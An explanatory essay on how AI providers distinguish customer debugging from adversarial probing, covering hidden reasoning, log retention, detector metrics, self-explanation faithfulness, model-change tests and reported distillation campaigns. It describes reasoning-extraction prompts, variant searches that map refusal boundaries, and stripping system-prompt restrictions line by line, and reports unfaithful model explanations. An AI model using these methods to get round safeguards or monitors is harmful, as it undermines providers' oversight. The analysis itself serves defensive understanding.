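# Telling Customer Debugging of an AI Model from Adversarial Probing

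## Questions about a model's own answers, and what a provider sees of them

People who build products on a language model often have to ask it why it gave an answer, why it declined a request, or what instructions it was following. These are introspective questions, meaning questions about the model's own output, reasoning, instructions or limits. Someone who asks them to make their own use of the model work is doing customer debugging, while someone who asks them to learn something for use against the provider (the company that runs the model) or its safeguards is doing adversarial probing. Providers want to stop the probing but have to support the debugging, and the two can look alike.

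### The insurer's letters

In a constructed example, an insurer runs an assistant that summarises claim letters for its staff. Its software sends each letter to a model provider, which returns a summary. The model refuses to summarise a few letters, including one about a house fire. An engineer at the insurer makes 300 variants of that letter, each with a sentence cut or reworded, and sends them all in one afternoon. The engineer also sends questions such as "which part of this made you decline?" and "set out the reasoning behind your last answer", hoping to find the sentence that causes the refusal and get the letters summarised.

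A second account sends the same 300 queries, word for word. The person behind it, the prober, has no letters to summarise and wants to map where the model refuses, to use against its safeguards later.

The engineer sees several possible causes for the refusal. One is the system prompt, the instructions that a developer places before the user's message and that users often cannot see. Months ago, a colleague may have added an instruction not to discuss crime, and this letter mentions arson. The model may also have learned to decline during training. Or the refusal may have come from a safety classifier, a separate program that scores queries or answers and can block them.

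According to *Refusals and fallback*, a documentation page from Claude's developer, Anthropic, a classifier's refusal arrives as a normal response with a label. The label usually names a policy area, such as cyber harm or biological harm, and comes with a short explanation, though both fields can be empty. So the engineer could learn that a classifier had blocked the letter, and perhaps under which policy. Nothing in the format identifies which sentence caused the refusal, so the obvious way to find out is to split the letter up and resend the pieces.

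### Why providers hide the reasoning

The engineer is asking for reasoning that the provider may not show. Many models now write working text before they answer. Ronacher (2026) explains in *What Is Reasoning* that this is ordinary text: training teaches the model to write into a scratchpad, markers separate the scratchpad from the answer, and software routes it into a separate stream. The text is called hidden reasoning when the provider withholds that stream or shows only a summary of it, as providers began to do in 2024.

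OpenAI hid the reasoning of its o1 models from the start, and *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) explains why. The company wanted to be able to read the reasoning for warning signs, such as a plan to manipulate the user. The model had to write freely for this to work, so OpenAI would not train the reasoning to comply with its policies, and it did not want to show users text without that training. It also cited user experience and competitive advantage, and acknowledged that the decision had disadvantages. OpenAI's later developer guide, *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, gives only safety as the reason.

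In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the developer Simon Willison read "competitive advantage" as a wish to keep other companies from training on the reasoning. Training one model on the outputs of another is called distillation. Laboratories routinely distil their own models into smaller and cheaper ones, as Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) notes. Distilling someone else's model without permission, in order to copy it, is called model extraction. Reasoning text is useful for this purpose because it contains the steps as well as the result.

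Anthropic now says openly that it encrypts the reasoning to hinder illicit distillation. It gave this reason in *Preserved thinking*, a notice to developers from late 2026, and conceded there that the tighter rules it was announcing would also interfere with some legitimate software.

Anthropic's *Thinking* states that no setting on Claude models returns the raw reasoning. A customer can get a summary written by a different model, but on the newer models the customer has to ask for it. A request to write out the reasoning in the answer itself may be refused under a category named "reasoning extraction", and the engineer's "set out the reasoning behind your last answer" is close to such a request. Anthropic tells developers that they may ask for a short explanation or for the evidence behind a result. It lists requests for reasoning "verbatim or in full" among the common triggers, along with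 templates that contain a field for reasoning, which an insurer's software might well have.

Anthropic reports low volumes of false positives in this category as of September 2026 but gives no rate. It cites the low volumes as its reason for charging customers for the refused requests. The category depends on what a request asks for, regardless of who is asking, so refusing an honest engineer who wants the full reasoning may not count as a false positive. Filters in this area do misfire. Ronacher could not get OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra to check the spelling of his essay on reasoning, which he attributed to safety filters.

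Customers complained in 2025 when Google replaced the raw reasoning of its Gemini 2.5 Pro model with summaries. VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind* reported that developers had used the raw text to see where the model's logic went wrong, and that one described being left to "guess". In *Massive Regression*, a thread on Google's developer forum, users wrote that they had relied on the reasoning to find flawed assumptions and revise their prompts. Google acknowledged in the same thread that the summaries lacked the depth people needed, "especially for debugging prompts".

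It is less certain how much the raw text explained. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, told VentureBeat that most users cannot make sense of it. He and his co-authors point to experiments in which models trained on false reasoning with correct results learned to solve problems just as well as models trained on carefully chosen reasoning. If that is right, the reasoning a developer reads in the scratchpad may not be what caused the answer. Still, the developers in the thread had found the raw text useful, and after its removal their nearest substitute was to ask the model introspective questions.

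### What the provider has on record

Providers differ in how much text they keep. By default, OpenAI keeps logs for up to 30 days to detect abuse, and these may contain prompts, responses and the outputs of its classifiers. Approved customers can have their content left out of the logs, an arrangement called zero data retention. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company does not by default keep conversations from software that connects directly to its models, except on its most capable models, where it requires them to be kept for 30 days. It may keep flagged material for up to two years. By November 2026 the 30-day rule covered six models, with a temporary exemption for some business customers, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*.

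The reason for the 30 days, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026), is that some attacks become visible only across many requests. Its example is an attacker who tries the same prompt in hundreds of slightly different wordings until one gets through. The engineer's requests that afternoon follow the same pattern, so this reason applies directly to the insurer. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) makes a similar case, listing repeated probing of safeguards, coordination across accounts and threats disguised as routine research as risks that a single exchange may not reveal.

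A provider can collect data about the circumstances of each request as well as its text. OpenAI's business records include account information, usage statistics and billing. Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* (2024), since replaced, lists payment details, internet address, device type, time zone and times of access. The July 2026 version adds identity verification, according to a summary by ConductAtlas, which tracks such policies. Both versions exclude data that Anthropic processes on behalf of business customers, so they show what kinds of data a provider can collect, but not what Anthropic holds on an insurer.

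Payment, network, device or identity data become linking evidence when they tie accounts to each other or to a known person. A detector that works without them, and sees only what accounts ask, is a query-only monitor. In the constructed case the records look like this:

| Record | Engineer's account | Prober's account | Same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 300 variants of one letter, with questions about the refusals | The same, word for word | Yes |
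| Timing | One afternoon, at a script's pace | One afternoon, at the same pace | Yes |
| Volume | 300 queries | 300 queries | Yes |
| Account data | Two-year-old company account, paid by invoice, connecting from the firm's network | Week-old account, prepaid card, connecting from a rented server | No |

A query-only monitor can use only the top three rows, and they are identical. No row records the purpose, which is what the provider wants to know.

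The account data differ here because the example was written that way, and even so the differences are only suggestive. Account age seems to help somewhat. Anthropic applied its new restrictions on reasoning to recently opened accounts first, because it saw the highest concentration of distillation-related abuse there. But a consultant who opened an account last week to fix a client's software would look much like the prober, and a thief using the insurer's stolen credentials would look like the engineer. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* mentions the theft of business customers' credentials among the misuse the company has seen.

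The provider may also know which firm sent a query but not which engineer. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends, but does not require, that a business attach a scrambled identifier for each end user to its queries. OpenAI's *Safety checks* lists responses to flagged activity that range from delaying an answer for further checks to blocking the individual user. For its specialised cybersecurity models, OpenAI warns that it may suspend the whole organisation if the customer supplies no such identifiers, so an insurer could lose its assistant because of one engineer's queries.

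The company that made the model doesn't always hold the text. When a customer uses Anthropic's most capable models through Amazon's cloud service, the retained data stay in Amazon's environment. Under the safeguards Anthropic announced for businesses in September 2026, the insurer could keep the logs in its own cloud storage while Anthropic's automated systems scan them, and the flags would go to the insurer's staff. OpenAI is building a similar system, in which it can see an alert's category and severity but can't read the content. Under either arrangement, the people best placed to judge the 300 letters work at the insurer and can ask the engineer about them.

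### Counting hits and false alarms

A detector that sorts probing from debugging can miss a prober or flag an engineer. Suppose it examines 1,100 accounts whose purposes are known, with these invented results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing accounts | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Debugging accounts | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The detection rate is the share of adversarial cases that the detector flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of benign cases that it flags, here 50 out of 1,000, or 5%. Both rates are needed to judge a detector, since one that flags everyone has a detection rate of 100% but also a false-positive rate of 100%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are adversarial, here 80 out of 130, or about 62%. It falls as attackers become rarer, even if both rates stay the same.

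The number of false positives also depends on whether the detector scores single queries or accounts. The engineer's queries from one afternoon can count as 300 false positives if it scores queries, but as only one if it scores accounts. A rate published without its unit is therefore hard to interpret.

A query-only monitor has to give the insurer's engineer and the prober the same label, so it mislabels one of them.

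### Harmful requests and jailbreaks

Much of the work on screening queries aims instead to spot requests for harmful content, such as instructions for making malware, or jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to produce something it would otherwise refuse. OpenAI's 2024 tests of o1-preview, an early version of o1, covered both and also checked that the model still answered harmless prompts that look risky. The model gave safe answers to 96% of a set of jailbreaks written by people, against 77% for the older GPT-4o, and complied with 93% of the harmless borderline prompts in OpenAI's own set, against 91%. Building tests like these requires someone to label each prompt, which they can usually do from the prompt alone.

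Purpose also matters in cybersecurity and the life sciences, where Anthropic warns that legitimate research can trigger its cyber and biology classifiers. A reader can see the potential danger in those cases because the answer itself could help someone write malware or culture a pathogen, whereas a summary of a letter about a house fire could not. Anthropic's example of a prompt used for illicit distillation is a request for the model to act as an expert data analyst with "complete and transparent reasoning", and the company grants that it "may seem benign on its own". Anthropic used internet addresses, request metadata and other linking evidence to trace such campaigns to particular laboratories.

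The 300 variants resemble a jailbreak in form, so a monitor built to catch jailbreaks might flag them. But a successful jailbreak leaves a harmful answer in the log, where the provider can find it, while a successful variant leaves a summary of a claim letter, whether the insurer or the prober sent it.

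## What customers do when they debug a model

The insurer's engineer first asks the model why it declined, since this takes only one request. The model gives a fluent explanation, but it may be wrong. To check it, the engineer has to run experiments, which fill the logs with near-identical queries.

### How far to trust the model's own explanation

An explanation is faithful if it names what actually drove the decision. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) tests for this by checking whether the explanation mentions a factor if, and only if, inserting that factor changes the decision. For example, if the model refuses to summarise the house-fire letter when it contains the word "arson" but summarises it when the word is removed, a faithful explanation of the refusal mentions arson.

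Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured how much such explanations are worth to someone trying to predict a model. They gave 18 models cases to decide, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and had each model explain its answer. A second model then predicted what the first would decide in a similar case that differed in at most two details. It predicted once without the explanation and once with it. Over 7,000 pairs of cases, the explanations raised the accuracy of the predictions by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, depending on the model. Because a predictor that is already right most of the time has little room to improve, the researchers also calculated the share of the possible gain:

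gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

A predictor that improves from 70% to 79% has gained 9 of a possible 30 points, for a score of 30%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%. Explanations written by other models, even stronger ones, helped less than a model's own, so the models seem to have some knowledge of themselves.

But between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled all five predictors. In one case GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on into four men and swerving into four women. It drove on, and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved.

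The reasoning that a model writes before its answer has similar gaps. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested 12 reasoning models on questions with hints and examined 10,276 answers that a hint had influenced. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them, ranging from 39.7% for the worst model to 89.9% for the best. A second way of grading the same material gave an average of 82.6%, so the figure depends a good deal on the grader.

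*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper that doubts these explanations come from real introspection, also points out that asking for an explanation may affect the model's decision. An engineer who adds "and explain why" to the summary request is testing a slightly different request.

So engineers should treat the model's answer as a guess about the cause. If the answer identifies the mention of arson as the cause, the engineer still has to remove that mention and see what happens.

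### Experiments on the prompt

The customer first resends the letter unchanged, because the model may not refuse it every time. Models usually pick each token (a word or piece of a word) partly at random. Results also vary for reasons the customer can't control, such as which other requests the provider's computers are processing at that moment. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) repeatedly sent GPT-4.1 the one-character prompt "x" over two weeks, and the probabilities it assigned to its first token kept fluctuating.

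Suppose the model refuses the original letter six times out of ten. If a variant gets through once, that is weak evidence that the change helped, since the original would have got through 40% of the time. A variant that was no better than the original would still get through three times in a row about 6% of the time, and four times in a row about 3%. An engineer who wanted to run each of the 300 variants five times would have to send 1,500 requests.

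Changing one phrase at a time applies the definition of faithfulness directly, since a phrase mattered if removing it ends the refusal. The method fails when either of two sentences is enough to cause the refusal, because cutting one leaves the other in place. Mayne and colleagues make a related criticism of earlier research that varied one concept at a time and so missed how factors combine. For a letter of 20 sentences, cutting each sentence once takes 20 queries, while cutting every pair takes 190.

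To find the exact wording behind a refusal, the customer can also remove single words. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), a study of models that refuse harmless requests, did this with Llama models, removing one token at a time to see which ones the response depended on. Researchers can run a Llama model on their own machines, where no provider sees the requests, but the insurer's engineer has to send the provider a request for every deletion.

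The engineer also has to decide what counts as a refusal. The human graders in *Refuse without Refusal* were told to count replies that look helpful but leave out the core information, which a search for "I can't help with that" would miss. According to *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025), open-source tools detect refusals much less well than proprietary models, so a customer may well use a second model to grade the replies. The same study notes that users generally prefer refusals that come with an explanation. A precise explanation would also spare the engineer most of this searching.

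If the letter doesn't seem to be the cause, the system prompt may be. The engineer can delete one line of the prompt, resend the letter, put the line back and delete the next. Engineers call this ablation, and Anthropic does it to its own products. In the insurer's case, the likely cause is the colleague's old instruction not to discuss crime. But the provider's logs will show an engineer removing restrictions one by one and checking after each whether the model has become more willing to comply.

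Once the letters go through, a careful customer saves them as a test suite and reruns it after every change to the prompt or the model. The suite has to stay the same so that results can be compared, and it includes the cases that caused trouble before. Frequent runs get expensive. Chauvin and colleagues mention DailyBench, a public project that tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

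### Checking whether the provider changed the model

Sometimes the test results get worse even though the customer has changed nothing. The provider may have updated the model, altered its hidden instructions, or moved to a compressed version that costs less to run. Customers can't inspect the model, so they compare its answers with earlier ones or with answers from a copy they trust.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a statistical test for whether a service is running the same model as a trusted copy. The customer sends about 25 prompts to both, roughly ten times each. The test measures the similarity of two answers to the same prompt by counting the positions at which they have the same token. It adds together the average similarity within each set of answers, then subtracts twice the average similarity between the sets. The result should be near zero if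 both sets come from the same model. To check whether a larger result could be chance, the customer shuffles the answers between the sets many times and recalculates it each time.

With false alarms held to 5%, the test detected compressed or watermarked models in a median of 77.4% of trials. The researchers then tried it on 31 commercial endpoints (an endpoint is one model as served by one provider) that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Each check cost less than a dollar. Eleven endpoints gave answers that differed statistically from those of the model Meta had released.

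Later methods are cheaper and their queries look stranger. Chauvin and colleagues sent only the letter "x" as a prompt and requested one token back with log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each possible token. They sent this query to 189 endpoints every hour for over four months and found 37 suspected unannounced changes. All but three affected models with public weights, where customers might expect the most stability. They found none on the 19 OpenAI endpoints they tracked. They could not confirm the changes with the providers they asked. xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

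Many services don't return log-probabilities. To detect model changes on these services, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, sent large numbers of short random inputs, three times each, to find some for which the model's output varied between two answers. Even a very small change to the model makes one of the two answers more common, so repeating these inputs a few times a day is enough to detect it. Over 23 days, they saw lasting changes on 8 of 53 endpoints. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of these changes, in which the provider had redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different model.

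Customers who buy access through a reseller have more reason to check which model they are getting. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied Gao and colleagues' test to three unofficial resellers and found, for example, that one reseller's "GPT-5" gave answers statistically different from the official model's. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a check that costs less than five cents. It sends 250 queries in all, repeating five trivial questions such as picking a number or a colour from a list. The paper also found that the same model can fail the check if its configuration has changed. A failed check therefore shows the customer that something is different, but not what, and the next step is to send more queries.

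These tests are closely related to techniques for working out which model is behind a service, and Chauvin and colleagues note that one can often be converted into the other. They also cite earlier work that used log-probabilities to recover internal details of proprietary models. In September 2025, Chauvin and colleagues noticed that OpenAI had begun to require at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models. This blocked their one-token requests there, and they do not know why OpenAI made the change.

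Each of these activities has a suspicious reading:

| Activity | What the logs show | What a monitor might take it for |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model why | Questions about reasoning or instructions, often just after a refusal | An attempt to extract hidden reasoning or a system prompt |
| Re-running one prompt | Bursts of identical requests | Collecting outputs to train another model |
| Changing one phrase | Long runs of near-duplicates | A search for a jailbreak |
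| Finding the wording behind a refusal | Near-duplicates that stop once one gets through | Mapping the safeguards |
| Removing system prompt lines | The same message under instructions with different lines missing | Stripping out restrictions |
| Running a test suite | The same batch after every update, perhaps from several accounts | Coordinated automation |
| Checking for a changed model | Single letters, random strings or trivial questions, repeated for weeks | Identifying the model in order to attack or copy it |

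### The Claude Code complaints of 2026

In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, the model reads and edits a software project's files. In early April 2026, a long report on GitHub argued that the tool had become much worse since February. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* traced the account that posted it to Stella Laurenzo of the chipmaker AMD. According to the full text, benvanik's *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (2026), Claude wrote the report from the logs of the developer who posted that copy. It drew on 6,852 sessions, 234,760 tool calls (single actions such as reading or editing a file) and 17,871 blocks of the model's thinking, from 30 January to 1 April.

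The main finding was that the model worked differently over time. It read 6.6 files per edit up to 12 February and 2.0 between 8 and 23 March. The share of edits to files it had not recently read rose from 6.2% to 33.7%, and the developer interrupted it about six times as often.

The report also tried to measure the model's thinking after its text disappeared from the logs during the week from 5 March, leaving only a signature. McCanna's *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic* explains that this signature is an encrypted form of the reasoning, to which Anthropic holds the key. In 7,146 older blocks that had both text and signature, the two lengths had a correlation of 0.971, so the report could estimate the length of the missing text from the signature. By this estimate, the median block had shrunk from about 2,200 characters in early February to 720 by the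 end of the month, before the text disappeared, and to about 600 afterwards. The report linked the decline in quality to this loss of thinking, which it said users couldn't see because the text was hidden.

Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied on Hacker News under the name bcherny. He wrote that hiding the thinking was "a UI-only change" that didn't affect how much the model thought, and suggested that the missing text had misled Claude when it analysed the logs. He said two other changes did affect thinking. Since 9 February the model had decided for itself how long to think, a mode called adaptive thinking, and in early March Anthropic had lowered the default effort from high to medium. He also said that most people don't look at the thinking. Several people who do replied to him, including a user who often noticed while reading it that the prompt was missing an instruction, a use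 that doesn't require the thinking to be faithful.

Other users sent Cherny the identifiers of sessions that had gone wrong, and he read five transcripts. He later commented that these sessions had been set to high effort throughout, but the model had done no reasoning in the turns where it made things up. Adaptive thinking seemed to be allocating too little reasoning to some turns.

On 23 April the company published a postmortem, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. It traced the complaints to three changes in the product:

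| Change | In effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default effort | 4 March to 7 April | Less thinking, which users experienced as lower intelligence |
| Clearing old thinking from idle sessions | 26 March to 10 April | A bug cleared it again at every turn, so the model forgot why it was doing things |
| An instruction to keep answers short | 16 to 20 April | Worse code; one test showed a 3% drop |

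Customers who connected their own software directly to the models were not affected. At first, neither Anthropic's staff, who used the tool themselves, nor its tests reproduced the problems. The bug had passed human and automated code review, and two unrelated internal experiments helped hide it. Anthropic found the harm done by the third change by removing lines from the system prompt (ablation) and running a broader set of tests. It said that users who sent feedback or posted "specific, reproducible examples" made the fixes possible. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* that the company had at first implied that users were largely to blame.

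Laurenzo was right that Claude Code had got worse, and the lower default effort confirms that less thinking was part of the reason. Willison (2026) also took the postmortem to show that the complaints had real causes in the software around the models. Cherny's correction about the display looks sound too, since the report's own figures put most of the loss of thinking before the text disappeared. But that timing also means hidden text can't fully explain the figures, because the February estimate came from signatures.

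The postmortem explains little of the pattern in these logs. Reads per edit had already fallen to 2.8 in the week of 16 February, more than two weeks before the first of the three changes. The second change came in the last week of the data, and the third came after the data ended. The report's author wrote in the Hacker News thread that he had been running at maximum effort with adaptive thinking switched off. If so, the lower default should not have affected him either. The switch to adaptive thinking on 9 February fits the dates better, but it would not have affected him if he had disabled it from the start, and the postmortem does not list it as a cause.

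Other claims in the report are weaker. It inferred that Anthropic was rationing thinking when its computers were busy. Anthropic says it never intentionally degrades its models, and the report's own data show slightly less thinking outside working hours than during them. The report also says that requests rose eightyfold from February to March, from 1,498 to 119,341, while the developer typed about the same number of prompts. Part of the increase was deliberate, because he had gone from at most three sessions at a time to ten or more. February's request count also seems incomplete, because he typed 5,608 prompts that month and each prompt needs at least one request.

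This was customer debugging, whatever its faults, but a monitor could easily have misread it. An account whose recorded traffic grows eightyfold in a month, with many automated sessions running at once, looks like large-scale collection of outputs. A script searched the model's replies for phrases such as "should I continue" and automatically told it to continue. The developer had also placed a proxy between Claude Code and Anthropic to check whether any thinking text was still arriving. A company worried about distillation might find that more alarming than the volume of traffic. The most suspicious step was estimating the length of hidden reasoning from its encrypted form. The log files were on the developer's own machine, but Claude analysed them, so the work went through the model whose reasoning was being measured.

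## What makes probing adversarial

The developer who estimated the length of Claude's hidden reasoning wanted his programming tool to work again. A competitor could make the same estimate to help copy the model. That would be reconnaissance, the stage of an attack in which someone gathers information before doing harm.

### Reconnaissance against a model

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, grouped into tactics by the attacker's goal. Reconnaissance covers gathering information to plan an attack, and discovery covers learning about a system that the attacker can already use. Most adversarial probing belongs under discovery, because the prober has an account and is asking the model questions. *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (Pogorelec, 2026) lists ten tactics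 that US agencies saw in the copying of American models. The list includes discovery but not reconnaissance, although the everyday meaning of "reconnaissance" covers both.

NIST, the US standards agency, has its own taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. The 2025 edition sorts them by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and classifies model extraction as a privacy attack. Both schemes presuppose an attacker. A provider can use them to name what an attacker does, but not to determine whether the person asking is one.

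A prober may want the system prompt. It can contain work that the company behind a product wants to keep private, and reading the instructions shows the prober what to get around. In *Trade Secrets 2026*, the lawyers Gershenson and Pope (2026) discuss prompts that a company called Pathway allegedly used to get proprietary information. Other probers want to know which model a product runs on, since a known weakness of that model will probably work on the product too. The trivial questions that customers use to check a reseller's model would help these probers identify it.

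Probers also look for the limits of safeguards. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an unnamed laboratory that sent more than 12,000 requests, each trying a different technique for getting Claude to reveal its reasoning. The vast majority failed, but the laboratory then used the successful techniques in a larger campaign. The test requests were reconnaissance in the strict sense, because the laboratory learned from them what would work and the harm came later.

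Collecting reasoning to train a rival model fits the word "probing" less well, since each answer is already training material and there may be no later step. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation*, a brief from an industry body, calls reasoning a prime target. It also describes people asking a model to criticise reasoning, or to explain how it grades an answer, in order to train another model on the replies. The brief acknowledges that each of these methods has benign uses. For instance, a customer who uses a second model to grade replies as refusals or non-refusals may well ask it to explain a grade that looks wrong.

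### The reported campaigns

Most of what the public knows about adversarial probing comes from providers who say they were targeted. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (12 February 2026) described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to make Gemini write out its full reasoning. Google said its systems recognised the attack in real time and protected the reasoning. It didn't name a culprit, though it attributed extraction attempts in general to companies and researchers around the world. It inferred the aim from the breadth of the prompts, which seemed designed to help reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. A firm testing a multilingual product would also send varied prompts in many languages and, judging by the complaints about Gemini 2.5 Pro, might want the full reasoning too.

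Eleven days later Anthropic accused the Chinese laboratories DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. It counted over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or roughly 670 per account. The insurer's engineer might need 1,500 exchanges to track down one refusal. Volume surely varied widely between the fraudulent accounts, but many can't have stood out by volume alone.

Some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind an answer it had already finished and write it out step by step. Anthropic regards this as a way to produce training data in bulk. The engineer's request to "set out the reasoning behind your last answer" is almost the same. An unfaithful reply would mislead the engineer, but it might still be useful for training if Kambhampati is right about false reasoning.

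Anthropic explained how it had identified each laboratory. DeepSeek's accounts sent synchronised traffic and shared payment methods, and request metadata led to particular researchers. Similar metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. Anthropic identified MiniMax from request metadata and evidence about the infrastructure, and the timing of the activity fitted the company's public product plans. Anthropic was still monitoring MiniMax's traffic when it released a new Claude model, and MiniMax moved nearly half of that traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

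According to Anthropic, the volume, structure and focus of the prompts also differed from normal use. These differences might be enough to notice a campaign, but the evidence Anthropic gave for who was behind each one came from outside the text of the prompts.

Anthropic's September report covered seven laboratories and much larger numbers.

| Laboratory | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
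|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count |
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Zhipu (also called Z.AI) | Not named | Over 3.4 million in 17 days |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 in 20 days |
| SenseTime | Not named | No count |

Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about 850 per account. Anthropic again claimed high confidence in its attributions, but it said less than it had in February about what linked the accounts to most of the laboratories.

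In an April memo, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused mostly China-based groups of copying American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued a joint advisory, AA26-251A, on the copying of American models by Chinese companies. The agencies said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness".

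The agencies also said the companies had "sophisticated quality evaluation frameworks to detect defensive countermeasures". CyberInsider explains these as checks that show when a provider has degraded or altered its answers. Customers run checks for the same thing, such as the comparison with a trusted copy that Gao and colleagues designed. The agencies advise providers to alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling them, so a customer whose answers have become worse now has one more possible cause to rule out.

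### How far to believe the accusers

All of these accounts come from the accusers. The Japanese security writer 三村 (2026) points out in *米政府、中国AI企業6社の「産業規模の蒸留」を名指し DeepSeek・Moonshot・Alibabaなど* that the agencies have not published the raw access logs behind their attributions. 三村 also reports that China's foreign ministry rejected the advisory the next day as false accusations and smears, and said the country's AI progress came from its own innovation. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* quotes a similar dismissal by a Chinese embassy spokesman and adds that none of the six companies responded to requests for comment.

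The advisory isn't fully independent of the companies' reports. It repeats Anthropic's February account of MiniMax switching to a new Claude model within 24 hours. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), it also draws on industry disclosures about networks of fraudulent accounts. SecureWorld notes that the agencies infer that the Chinese state probably knew about the campaigns, but offer no direct evidence that it ordered or coordinated them.

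Some of the dates don't fit either. The agencies list twelve models that DeepSeek supposedly used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. R1 came out in early 2025, but the list includes GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out that September. DeepSeek kept updating its models, so the agencies may have later versions in mind, but then the period they give is too short.

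Other critics accept that copying happens but question how much it should count against the accused. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* notes that artists, authors and media organisations are suing American AI companies for training on their work without permission, and that distilling other people's models is common in legitimate research. CSET's *The AI arms race's sneakiest tactic* (2026), a notice from a Georgetown University research centre, mentions a debate in Washington over whether distillation is a major security threat or a manageable technical problem.

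The general claim looks well supported. Google and Anthropic each reported large-scale attempts to collect reasoning from their models, and Anthropic says that in some cases industry partners saw activity by the same groups on their own platforms. Outsiders can't check the evidence for which laboratories were responsible, although the February account is specific enough that those laboratories could try to rebut it. Neither Google nor Anthropic says how many ordinary accounts its methods flagged, and that number matters more for telling debugging from probing than the laboratories' identities do.

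### What a detector is meant to detect

To count those ordinary accounts, a provider would first have to decide what makes a query adversarial. It could judge by purpose, and ask whether the sender wants to use the answer against the provider or its safeguards. It could judge by act, and look at what the answer would reveal, such as hidden reasoning, someone else's system prompt or the point where a safeguard takes effect. Or it could judge by permission, and ask whether its terms allow this sender to make this request and use the answer as they intend.

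Published definitions mix the three. Google Threat Intelligence Group defines model extraction mainly by its purpose, as systematic probing, through legitimate access, for information used to train a new model. It adds that distilling Gemini without permission breaks Google's terms. The Frontier Model Forum calls distillation authorised if it happens within a company or under an open-source model's permissive licence, and says that adversarial distillation often breaks a developer's terms. Anthropic defines illicit distillation as a covert, industrial-scale campaign to copy a model's capabilities without authorisation. That definition suits a report about Alibaba, but it doesn't help with a single suspicious account, because it excludes the prober who sends 300 variants of the house-fire letter from one account.

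The definitions give different results in cases a provider could easily encounter. Suppose the provider's terms forbid testing safeguards without approval, opening extra accounts to get around usage limits, using the model at a company that builds rival models, and training other models on its answers.

Suppose a safety researcher without approval sends several hundred variants of a borderline request to find out where the model stops refusing, and plans to report any gap to the provider. The researcher's purpose is benign, but the act is adversarial because the answers map the limits of a safeguard, and the queries also break the provider's terms. If a monitor flags the account, a provider that judges by purpose has to record a false positive, while one that judges by act or permission can record a correct detection.

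The provider could ask the researcher to explain, but an attacker can give the same explanation. Google reports that APT31, a hacking group based in China, told Gemini that it was a security researcher trying out a tool, while directing the model to analyse test results against specific American targets. The group was using Gemini to scout other systems, not probing the model itself, but a prober could tell the same story. Even a well-meaning researcher can cause harm by publishing the map of the safeguard before the provider has closed the gap, because other people can then use it.

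In another case, a company choosing which model to buy runs its own benchmark, a fixed set of test questions, on several candidates. It spreads the work over ten accounts to finish before a deadline. Using ten accounts breaks the terms, but nothing else it does, and the answers show only how well the model does the work it is sold for. SecureWorld names benchmarking and heavy use by large customers as the activities that a detector could confuse with distillation. A provider that judges use by whether it was permitted would count a flag on this company as correct, even though the monitor had mistaken a prospective customer for someone copying the model.

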